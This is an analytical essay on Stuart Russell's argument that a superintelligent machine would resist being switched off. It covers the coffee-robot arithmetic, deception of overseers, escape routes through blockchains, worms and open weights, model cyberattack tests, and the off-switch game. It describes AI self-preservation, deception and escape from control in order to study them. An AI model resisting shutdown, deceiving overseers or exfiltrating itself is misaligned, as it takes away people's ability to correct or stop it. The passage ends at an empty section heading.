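# Stuart Russell's reply to "Can't we just switch it off?"

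## What Russell argued, and why a machine might act before anyone reached the switch

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. In 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. It criticizes what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give an optimizing machine a fixed objective and set it going. He grants that this worked well while machines were stupid and could affect little. If somebody put in the wrong objective, they had a good chance of switching the machine off, fixing the problem and trying again. He worries about superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds humans at making decisions in the real world, because he expects one with a fixed objective to resist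 being switched off.

Many people who hear this worry answer that someone could simply turn the machine off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article he adapted from the book for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Russell calls this perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's catalogue of arguments from people unworried by AI, lists it among their technical objections. Russell's reply in the book takes up less than a page.

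### Turing's remark about the power

Russell begins from a remark by Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science. Turing made it in a radio talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. His typescript, with handwritten changes, survives in the Turing Archive as *Can digital computers think?* (1951), but no sound recording does, according to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004). Turing was the third of five computing pioneers to speak in the series. The others mostly played down the newspapers' talk of "electronic brains", but Jones notes that Turing spent most of his time defending the view that it was not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains.

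Turing asked where we would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than we do. He said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not say that turning off the power would work, and in a lecture in Manchester the same year he said that we would at some stage have to expect the machines to take control.

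Russell describes Turing's remark slightly differently in different places. On page 135 of *Human Compatible* he quotes it at length and adds in passing that cutting the power is not really an option. On page 160 he gives it as an example of the first idea that comes to people's minds, and writes that Turing "speculates" about it. He is closer to the original in the magazine article, where he says that Turing raised the possibility without putting much faith in it. The proposal Russell wants to refute comes more from later AI researchers than from Turing.

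### The passage on pages 160 and 161

Most of Chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", deals with people who deny the risk or change the subject. Near the end, Russell turns to people who accept that there is a problem but ask, "Can't we just switch it off, put it in a box, work in human-machine teams, merge with the machines, or avoid putting in human goals?" He includes himself among those who look for an easy way out when they first understand the danger.

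Russell writes that switching the machine off won't work, because a superintelligence will have anticipated this and "taken steps to prevent it". It would do so because it is pursuing the objective that people gave it and knows that it will fail if they switch it off, not because it wants to stay alive.

Russell then argues that nobody could stop some of the systems "being contemplated" without tearing out much of "the plumbing of our civilization". He means smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in identical copies. To interrupt one, he says, someone would have to take control of a very large number of machines and undo the chain, which might destroy a large part of the Internet, the financial system, or both. He calls it debatable whether this robustness is a feature or a bug, but concludes that a superintelligent AI could certainly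 use it to protect itself.

Russell's claim is narrower than it may sound in retelling. He does not claim that any AI system was running beyond reach on a blockchain in 2019, or that a superintelligence would need a blockchain. The passage also doesn't mention Bitcoin or computer viruses, the two examples people tend to attach to the argument. The book's index lists "blockchain" (page 161) but not Bitcoin. The closest Russell comes to a program that spreads by copying itself is on page 141, where he recalls the film *Transcendence*. In the film, a man's mind is uploaded to a supercomputer and copies itself onto millions of other computers so that nobody can switch it off. Russell uses the film to illustrate what a machine might want, and gives no real case of software doing this.

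The magazine version replaces the blockchain paragraph with a comparison to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. The argument in this shorter version therefore rests entirely on what a superintelligence would foresee and prevent.

### Motive, foresight and means

The claim that the machine will have "taken steps" rests on three assumptions, any of which could be false while the others hold. The machine must have a motive, which it has if staying on serves its objective better than being switched off. It must be able to foresee that people may try to switch it off, and it must have the means to stop them.

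Russell's own example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, shows that a machine can have the motive and foresight to resist being switched off but lack sufficient means. HAL has a motive because the crew may interfere with its mission, and it has the foresight to act before they do. It kills four of the five astronauts, but the fifth, Dave, gets to the machine and switches it off. Russell comments that Dave presumably wins to keep the plot interesting, and that he would have lost to a truly superintelligent HAL. That may be right, but it is an assertion about means, and Russell argues for it much less closely in *Human Compatible* than he argues for the motive.

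Russell argues for the motive using a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. If the robot is intelligent enough, he writes on page 141, it will understand that it fails if someone switches it off before it has finished. He summarizes the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Disabling the off switch therefore becomes a subgoal of fetching coffee.

If a delivered cup scores 1 and a failure scores 0, a robot that leaves the switch alone has an expected score of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that someone switches it off before it gets back. If disabling the switch reduces the expected score by *c*, through lost time or the chance that the attempt goes wrong, a robot that disables it has an expected score of 1 − *c*. Disabling the switch is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *c*. If *p* is one in a hundred and *c* is one in a thousand,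 the expected scores are 0.99 and 0.999, so a machine that does nothing except maximize its score will disable the switch.

The robot doesn't need to feel fear to reason this way, and Russell says the same reasoning applies if its goal is to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi rather than fetch coffee. He calls staying on an instrumental goal, a subgoal that helps with almost any final goal, and he puts money, computing power and knowledge in the same class. A robot with a definite objective would protect itself anyway, so he considers Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which tells a robot to protect its own existence, completely unnecessary.

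The sum does depend on *c*, though. If interfering with the switch is difficult, or likely to provoke people into something worse, a robot with the same objective leaves the switch alone. The motive to stay on is very general, but whether a robot acts on it depends on how difficult and risky the available means are.

### "Unless we build these emotions into them"

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then directing AI research at Facebook, rejects the idea that a machine would have a motive to preserve itself. Russell quotes him as saying that there is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy, and that they won't have such destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them". The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker similarly argues that people who imagine AI deposing its masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.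 Yampolskiy's catalogue, *AI Risk Skepticism*, rightly separates the objection that self-preservation has to be programmed in from the objection that "we can always just turn it off", since the first disputes the machine's motive without addressing the switch.

Russell answers on page 166 that a machine will have a desire for self-preservation whether or not anyone builds it in, because self-preservation is a subgoal of whatever objective people do build in. This succeeds as a reply to the words he quotes, since LeCun and Pinker are talking about drives that evolution gave to animals, and the coffee robot has none of them.

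LeCun debated Russell and others online in late September 2019, after he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had told readers in an article not to fear the Terminator. Russell restated his case as a toy problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and he was right within the toy problem, because pressing the button loses the robot no reward, so *c* is zero and any *p* above zero is enough.

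Zador objected that nothing makes this the natural solution outside the toy example. He argued that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough not to fear retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. The point about retaliation is fair as a claim about *c*, but the force field example supports Russell's argument. Russell replied that a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off is among the things he is trying to avoid. His argument in chapter 6 requires only that the switch stop working, whether or not the robot uses violence.

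LeCun's objections were more practical. He said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay on, and anyone can turn it off. That is true of errands, but the argument is weaker for a task that takes years and fails for one that never finishes, such as computing the digits of pi. He also thought that people would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes.

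A designer can add a brake to this arithmetic by giving the robot a penalty *K* for tampering with the switch. Disabling the switch then brings 1 − *c* − *K*, so if *K* is 1 or more, doing so is never worth it, whatever the chance of interruption. LeCun is therefore right that a designer can remove the motive for any act that the designer has thought of and described. But the penalty doesn't cover acts that nobody described, such as persuading the robot's owner to stay out of the room.

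*Human Compatible* makes this point with a self-driving car. If the car is told to reach the airport as fast as possible, it drives at 180 miles per hour. When designers add the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic. They keep adding considerations until the car drives roughly as a skilled person would. Russell accepts that this approach works for cars, because engineers can test them in simulators and with professional drivers ready to take over. He writes that there are "no simulators and no do-overs" for a superintelligent system with global reach.

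LeCun would dispute the last part. He expects people to correct bad objectives when they notice the effects, and he cited his own employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that, in that case, capable engineers had put the wrong objective into an enormously powerful system, which LeCun had said only stupid people would do. The example partly supports each of them. It shows that wrong objectives get into use at scale, but the engineers did then change the objective. The software did nothing to stop them because it had no model of what they were doing and no way to interfere. Russell says in the book that such algorithms do not know, in any meaningful sense, that humans exist. By the reasoning of the coffee example, a machine that did know would have the same motive to prevent a change of objective as to prevent a shutdown, since a robot reassigned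 to making tea won't deliver the coffee either.

Elsewhere in the debate, Russell said the issue was what happens if people keep to the standard model and make machines better and better at achieving objectives. He said people can see the problem without knowing how a future machine will achieve them. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. He said such systems learned in advance to optimize an objective, then carried out the task without consulting it, so they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. If that description fits a system, the sum above describes its training but may not describe how it acts. Russell's claim still holds, but only as a conditional, and the coffee example can't establish how closely a given trained system behaves like its ideal maximizer. Russell's own remedy is to give up the fixed objective and build machines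 that are uncertain about what people want.

### What there is to foresee

Foresight is the least demanding of the three assumptions about a superintelligence. Turing mentioned the off switch on national radio, and any system that reads what people write about AI will find the idea many times. If superintelligence means being far better than people at real-world decisions, a system that overlooked the most obvious human countermove would hardly qualify.

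However, knowing that a switch exists is easier than knowing when somebody will reach for it, and Turing did speak of "strategic moments". Russell has a stronger argument here than the one he gives on page 161, but it is spread across other parts of the book. People press an off switch when they think something is wrong. On page 172 he writes that the best plan for a machine with a bad objective might include deceiving people into thinking the objective is reasonable until it has had time to achieve it. On page 138 he mentions the opening of the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, in which a superintelligent machine gradually takes economic and political control of the world while remaining essentially undetected. He also argues that a computer will usually find it easier to change what people want than to threaten or pay them, because it is in contact with them for hours every day and controls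 much of the information they see. A machine that did these things well would not need to act before anyone reached the switch, because nobody would be trying to reach it.

In some cases the machine doesn't need to deceive anyone. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) warns that "just turn it off" may create a false sense of security, partly because malevolent people could control powerful AI. The switch doesn't protect anyone else if those people control it too.

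Deception has to work from the start, though. A machine clever enough to want to hide its aims but not yet good at hiding them may give itself away, and people can then switch it off while they still can. Russell's claim covers only superintelligence, not that earlier stage. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with many clumsy attempts at deception along the way, can accept everything on page 161 and still expect the switch to be useful for a long time.

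### Is it like playing AlphaGo?

Russell addresses the means in the magazine article with a comparison to Go. We can no more "just switch it off", he writes, than we can beat AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a technical paper Russell co-wrote, had already suggested that switching off an advanced AI system may be no easier than beating AlphaGo.

The comparison is a good response to the word "just". Anyone can describe how to win at Go, but that doesn't help against a player who sees further ahead. Similarly, "turn off the power" describes a result, but not how to achieve it against an opponent working to prevent it.

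The comparison with Go is much weaker as evidence that people would lose. Go players have the same kind of stones, follow the same rules and take turns. With an AI system, people make many moves before the machine makes any. They choose the building, the hardware, the power supply and the network connections, and they can decide not to run the system at all. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and people facing a new AI system start with the equivalent of a great many. A better player can overcome some handicaps but not all. A superintelligent machine would, by definition, make good decisions, but that skill is of no use in a position where every available move loses.

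AlphaGo is an awkward example for Russell in another way. Its engineers could have switched it off in the middle of any game, because nothing it could do on the board affected the plug. On page 172, Russell gives two reasons why switching machines off used to work: they were stupid, and they had "a limited scope of action". AlphaGo was far from stupid at Go, but its scope of action was limited to one board.

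People would be worse off than the comparison with Go suggests, for two reasons. Go players know they are playing and can see all the stones, but people dealing with a deceptive machine might not know that a contest had begun or what the machine had already done. People also tend to give up the advantage they start with, because an AI system earns money by being connected to things. Russell points out that the Internet already supports machines that interact with billions of people every day. A switch is most useful while the machine runs only on computers its owners can reach, so its usefulness depends largely on whether software can get itself onto computers that no single person controls.

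## Software that no one can switch off: blockchains, Bitcoin and computer worms

Smart contracts, Bitcoin and computer worms have all been around long enough for us to check Russell's claim against them. They have survived bans, sanctions and police raids for different reasons, only some of which would help an AI system.

### Why a smart contract keeps running

A blockchain such as Ethereum has no central server. Thousands of computers in many countries keep copies of its record. To use a smart contract, a person sends the network a signed request and pays a fee. The network's rules pick one computer to gather the waiting requests into a block, the next part of the record. That computer runs the contract's code, writes down the result and sends the block to the others. Each of them repeats the computation and accepts the block only if it gets the same result.

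If somebody unplugs one of these computers, the others keep running, because they already have the program and the record, and the rules assign the next block to another computer. Many contracts have a kind of off switch, a function that lets an owner change or disable them. A contract without such a function is immutable, and its author has no more power over it than anyone else.

Like a vending machine, a contract does nothing until somebody sends it a request and pays for the work, so "keeps running" is slightly misleading.

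There are still two ways to stop an immutable contract. Someone who controlled most of the network's block-making power could leave out every request to the contract and ignore any block that included one. On Bitcoin that power comes from computing, and on Ethereum, since 2022, it comes from money that operators deposit. Even a majority could not make the contract pay the wrong person, because the other computers would check the result and reject it. The operators could also agree to install software with different rules, under which the contract loses its money or stops working. This is called a hard fork, because anyone who keeps the old software ends up on a separate chain.

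### Ethereum's operators reverse a theft

The DAO was an investment fund written as a smart contract on Ethereum in 2016. That June, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and drained more than 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, according to the blockchain.com page *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*. Nobody had a switch that could undo this. A group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to "steal the money back" (Fortune, 2016) and partly succeeded.

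The remaining option was a hard fork. On 15 July, Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could make that decision. Five days later, most operators had made it by switching to new software. The software moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had rescued, into a contract from which investors could withdraw their money. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85% of miners, the operators who made the blocks, were working on the new chain.

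This counts against Russell's description, three years later, of what it takes to interrupt a smart contract. Nobody had to take control of a very large number of machines, and the change did not disrupt the Internet or the financial system. The operators did not undo the chain either. The new rule, specified in the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, just transfers ether out of a list of accounts.

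A minority of operators refused the change and kept the old chain going under the name Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016) explained to users in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both chains. The theft was not reversed on the old chain. This favors Russell, because if the contract had been a dangerous program instead of a fund, the minority would have kept it available.

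The fork also took almost five weeks. It came in time only because the DAO's rules made the attacker wait several weeks before withdrawing the ether. A machine planning its own protection would be unlikely to leave such a delay in place.

### Bitcoin after China's mining ban

Bitcoin miners compete to add blocks by guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle, so a miner's influence depends on how many guesses its computers can make per second. Rauchs (2021) reports in *Geographic shift* that miners in mainland China made 75.53% of the world's guesses in September 2019. Their share had fallen to 44% by May 2021, when China's cabinet began a crackdown, according to the Inquirer's *US becomes largest bitcoin mining center as China ban bites*.

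Worldwide mining fell by 38% in June, and the mining that operators in China declared fell to almost nothing. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) puts the low point at 57.47 quintillion guesses per second on 27 June. By 21 December the rate was 193.64 quintillion, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a new high of 248.11 quintillion.

Bitcoin kept working throughout. Its rules adjust the difficulty of the puzzle about every two weeks, so new blocks came slowly for a while and then returned to their usual pace of about one every ten minutes. Miners moved much of the equipment abroad, and some kept working in China in secret. China's reported share rose from zero in August to about 22% in September. The Cambridge researchers doubted anyone could build so much hidden capacity in a month, and thought it more likely that many miners had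 never stopped and had been disguising their location.

The episode is good evidence that such a network can survive the sudden loss of a large part of its machines, but much weaker evidence that it can survive a determined attack. China's government wanted mining out of the country, and miners could ship their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States. The government did not seize the machines and use them against Bitcoin. In 2019, when three quarters of the world's mining was in China, it might have been able to gather the majority of mining power needed to block transactions.

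### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pool many users' coins so that outsiders cannot easily trace who paid whom. At first, its developers could update the contracts that hold the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty contracts impossible to change. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

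Six users sued, and on 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them. Judge Don Willett (2024) reasoned in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the law let the Treasury block only "property", which must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own code that nobody can change, remove or keep others from using. He observed that the immutable contracts "continue operating" whatever the Treasury did. The U.S. Department of the Treasury later told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had taken Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025.

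The judges were deciding what "property" means in a 1977 statute, so their ruling is not a finding that the software is unstoppable. They did not decide whether Ethereum's operators could jointly disable the contracts, as they had emptied the DAO, and the operators never tried to.

Governments also had some success against people involved with the software. Dutch police arrested one developer, and US prosecutors charged two others. For part of late 2022, most new Ethereum blocks came through intermediaries that left out transactions involving sanctioned addresses. Those transactions took longer but still went through, because other operators included them in their blocks. To stop them entirely, the majority would also have had to reject those operators' blocks.

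### Conficker and Emotet

A worm can run without the agreement of the computers' owners, most of whom don't know it is there. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, although a month earlier Microsoft had released a fix for the main flaw it used. In early 2009 Microsoft and other organizations formed the Conficker Working Group, which took over the Internet addresses that infected computers checked for instructions. This largely cut the worm off from its makers but did not remove it from the computers. Six years later, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology still counted nearly a million infected machines, long after the attackers had abandoned them.

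Conficker lasted so long because nobody had both the authority and a strong enough reason to clean every infected machine, not because it was too sophisticated to remove. Owners could clean their own machines with free tools, and in its later years the worm did little harm.

Emotet had people working to keep it running. Criminals spread it mainly through email attachments and sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021 police forces from eight countries took over its servers, and in April they used that access to remove it from infected machines around the world. It returned in November, when people with access to the code started rebuilding the network using computers already infected by another piece of malware.

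### Impossible, costly, or not worth the trouble

Software is impossible to stop only if no group of people could stop it, however much money and effort they spent. None of these cases meets that standard. Bitcoin and immutable contracts are hard to stop because someone has to gather a majority of the network's power or persuade its operators to change the rules. The last of Conficker could have been cleaned up, but it wasn't worth the effort. Police did stop Emotet, and then had to deal with people who wanted to bring it back.

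The disruption people will accept depends on what they stand to lose. Ethereum's operators accepted a bitter split to recover investors' money. Nobody would shut down a large part of the Internet to get rid of an old worm, but people might do so to stop a machine that threatened everyone. So the survival of software that few people badly wanted gone is poor evidence that a superintelligence would survive too.

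Russell can fairly reply that a willingness to pay helps only if people recognize the danger and agree to act in time. Conficker's makers could not argue with the working group about whether to act or persuade half of its members to leave, but a superintelligence might do both with a group trying to stop it.

### Could an AI system run on a blockchain?

A smart contract is hard to stop because every participating computer repeats every step. This repetition also means that the whole network does roughly the work of one slow machine, which is far too slow to run a large AI model.

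Amazon Ergo is a model with about 1.1 trillion weights. It uses about 55 billion of them to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. One token takes about 55 billion multiplications and as many additions. Ethereum counts a multiplication as 5 units of work and an addition as 3, so the arithmetic for one token comes to 440 billion units. At the end of 2025, the network allowed about 60 million units in a block and made a block every 12 seconds. At that rate, Ethereum would need about 7,300 blocks, or a full day, to produce one token, even if it did nothing else and fetching the weights used no units. If the limit were ten times higher, a sentence of ten tokens would still take a day.

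Russell has remarked that a superintelligence could use blockchains to protect itself. The more plausible reading is that a blockchain contract could hold money or instructions for an AI system that runs elsewhere. No bank could freeze the money, but any computers it paid for would be ordinary ones that their owners could unplug.

Worms are a closer comparison, because a worm really does run on the computers it reaches. The obstacle there is size. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which is ten million times as much as a worm of 100 kilobytes:

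10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes = 10⁷

Over a connection that carries 100 million bits per second, the worm arrives in less than a hundredth of a second and the model in about 22 hours. Some models are even larger, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry. To run at a useful speed, a model of this size also needs several specialized chips working together. Conficker could use almost any unprotected Windows computer, but nearly all of those machines would be useless for running a large model.

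That rules out hiding on millions of home computers, at least for models as large as today's best, but a model could still hide in data centers, which have the right chips and move terabytes every day. A copy can also survive without running. A terabyte fits on a single inexpensive disk, where it can sit unnoticed until somebody loads it onto suitable hardware. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer weights, so size will become less of an obstacle over time.

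### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers distribute copies of their own models by releasing the trained weights for anyone to download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines such models as having open weights. A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model by shutting down its own servers, but once it has published the weights, it cannot find and delete every copy.

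The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open model. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 177 days for Ergo, the best American open model. The true gap could be wider, because companies may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

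If the gap stays this small, people will be able within months to download a rough equal of any model now on sale, and no one will be able to take it back. This is the closest example in this history to software that no one can remove, and it doesn't require a machine to resist anything. Even if nobody can delete every copy of the file, each running copy depends on particular chips, and whoever owns those chips can turn them off. Shutting down the model everywhere would therefore depend on thousands of owners, who may not agree on when to do it, rather than on the developer.

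### Breaking into other people's computers

A private model that "escaped" would need to use other people's computers without their permission. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, describes two OpenAI models attacking the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

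The test conditions made the models' task easier. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the attacker a head start. A real company's defenders might have noticed an intruder that stayed for 15 hours. Even so, the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer, and in April the best model had only just beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network.

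An escaping model would also have to do more than get into a network. It would need to get its own weights out of its developer's computers, move a terabyte or more unnoticed, and find chips it could keep running on. The institute's RepliBench tests in April 2025 found that models at the time could do many of the separate steps in copying and sustaining themselves but posed no credible threat of completing the whole process. The models that beat Zero Energy are far more capable, so that finding is a poor guide to what they could do.

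An escaped model needs specialized chips, so it can run in fewer places than a worm can, and people can cut the power to its data center once they know which one it is. Finding the data center may be hard if the model's work looks like any other customer's. The owners may also not want to help. Emotet returned because it made money for the people who ran it, and an AI system could make far more.

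## The off-switch game: when a machine would let itself be switched off

Russell proposes removing the coffee robot's incentive to disable its off switch by replacing its fixed objective. The robot would instead try to satisfy a person's preferences, but start out unsure what they are. If that person reaches for the switch, the robot has probably got something wrong, so stopping serves its own aim better than carrying on. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, turns this idea into a small mathematical model.

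### One robot, one person, one decision

The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, and *U* may be negative. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a range of guesses. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which brings *U*, or switch itself off, which brings 0. It can also announce its plan and wait, and then the person either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0. Acting at once stands for anything that takes the decision away from the person, including disabling the switch. Both players get the same score, because the robot's only aim is to do well by the person.

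Russell works through an example on pages 196 to 200 of his book. A robot assistant is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. It believes that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it waits, there is a 40% chance that she dislikes the plan and stops it. In the other 60% of cases the value lies between 0 and 60, with an average of 30:

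0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18

Waiting is worth 8 more than booking on average, because it lets Harriet prevent the bad bookings, which make up 40% of the cases and would leave her 20 worse off on average.

The paper's first theorem generalizes this. Suppose the person lets the robot go ahead whenever *U* is zero or more and otherwise switches it off. Then waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that *U* could be positive and could be negative. The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the smaller of two amounts:

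Δ = min { E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

For the hotel these are 18, the advantage of waiting over switching off, and 8, its advantage over booking at once.

The theorem is a case of a familiar result about the value of information. Under standard assumptions, free information can't make a decision worse on average. The robot learns from Harriet's choice whether *U* is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would bring only a fraction of *U* and would never beat the better of acting and switching off. The robot defers because it expects her choice to depend on what is good for her.

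### People make mistakes

Harriet may choose badly. Russell accepts that a robot should defer less to someone who often does, and he gives the example of a self-driving car whose naughty two-year-old passenger wants to switch it off on the freeway. He gives no figures for the hotel, but they are easy to work out. If Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, however much is at stake, waiting is worth

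0.6 × 30 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 18 − 26*e*

If the human decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is still worth 15.4. Its value falls to 10, the same as booking immediately, when the error rate *e* is about 0.31. Above that rate, the robot books without asking.

The robot can tolerate Harriet's being wrong almost one time in three only because it is so unsure about the hotel. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a more confident robot, whose range runs from −10 to +90. Booking is then worth 40 and waiting 40.5, so an error rate of about 1.2% is enough to stop the robot deferring. If the range runs only from 5 to 15, the robot is still unsure of the exact value but certain that the plan is good. A sensible Harriet would never refuse, so the robot gains nothing by asking.

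| Range of *U* in the robot's belief | Acting | Waiting, if Harriet never errs | Incentive to wait | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | about 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | about 1.2% |
| +5 to +15 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A flat error rate is a little unfair to people, who usually make fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore let the chance of a wrong decision shrink as the stakes grow. If the robot's belief follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², they find that

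Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(*U*) is the chance that the person lets the robot act, π′ is how steeply that chance rises with *U*, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The term after the minus sign is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. The other term is what the robot gains because the person's choices follow *U*, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

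### Why not make the robot as unsure as possible?

Uncertainty about what Harriet wants can make a robot defer to her, but a robot that knows nothing about her preferences cannot tell which of many plans to propose. In the paper's simulations, the robot is most useful when it is exactly as unsure as its evidence warrants. Adding more uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

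Asking also takes up Harriet's time. If the inconvenience of each question exceeds 8, the hotel robot should book without asking. The more confident robot should do so if the inconvenience exceeds 0.5. Russell thinks this is right, and for hotels it is. It is less reassuring with a very capable machine, which would often be confident and would often act faster than anyone could answer.

### When the robot has learned all it can

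Russell says that a robot that watches Harriet for long enough will eventually stop deferring to her, because it becomes less unsure of what she wants. If its starting beliefs gave some probability, however small, to her real preferences, it ends up knowing them, and she never has cause to switch it off. If its starting beliefs ruled them out, it grows more and more certain of something false. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents, but the robot is sure from the start that the value is between 25 and 75 cents. The more it sees, the surer it becomes that the value is 25 cents. It then stops asking permission, just like a machine with a fixed and wrong objective.

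Russell's solution is to never rule out a possible preference in advance, though he admits this is hard in practice. A robot that manages the climate might weigh sea level, rainfall and hurricanes correctly and still turn the sky orange, because nobody put the color of the sky on its list of human preferences. To avoid this, it would have to notice that Harriet's choices make no sense given the list, and work out what is missing. In 2019 Russell knew of no working robot that could do this.

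*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, argues that the trouble would start earlier, while the robot is still unsure of its objective. Such a robot could do something the game leaves out. It could prevent people from switching it off, study them until it has learned all it can, and then act on what it has learned. If it can foresee that this would, by its own estimate, work better than deferring to less capable humans, it has a reason to resist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had recognized this gap. In their game the robot learns only from the person's use of the switch, which they call an important limitation because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

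Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The blog's example is a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It needs people only until they tell it the color. Russell replied that such a machine must have started out giving zero probability to everything except paperclips in one of three colors. He added that continuing to observe is an action like any other, so a machine that wasn't certain people would allow this would ask. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects to find any worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then pursues the average of whatever it still thinks possible, and he expects that average to be disastrous under any learning rule anyone now knows how to write.

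Ivan Vendrov, in *Updated Deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, mostly sides with Russell. He argues that if the possibilities a machine considers include people's real preferences, a machine that resists being shut down may be right that shutdown would be bad for them, so the problem is bad starting beliefs rather than deference. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that everything depends on the starting beliefs. But he says many researchers wanted a machine that accepts correction because they did not expect to get those beliefs right.

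Christiano's point seems decisive for the off switch. People want a switch in case the designers have made a mistake, but this robot leaves the switch alone only if the designers have avoided one particular kind of mistake. Russell told Yudkowsky that if the machine's final objective were slightly off, so that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would still do far better than on their own. That is true, but it measures the error by how much benefit is lost. A small omission from the objective can still lead to a bad result, as it did with the orange sky, where the robot's list was nearly complete.

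Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a small programming error can make a robot ignore an order to shut down. His robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances, and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a flipped sign in the code makes the robot count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot is still unsure what the human wants, but it takes the risk and ignores the shutdown order because nothing it could learn would change its choice. In 5% of all cases the risky action turns out to be worth −50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the robot can gain from all the other cases.

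### When the robot knows more than the person

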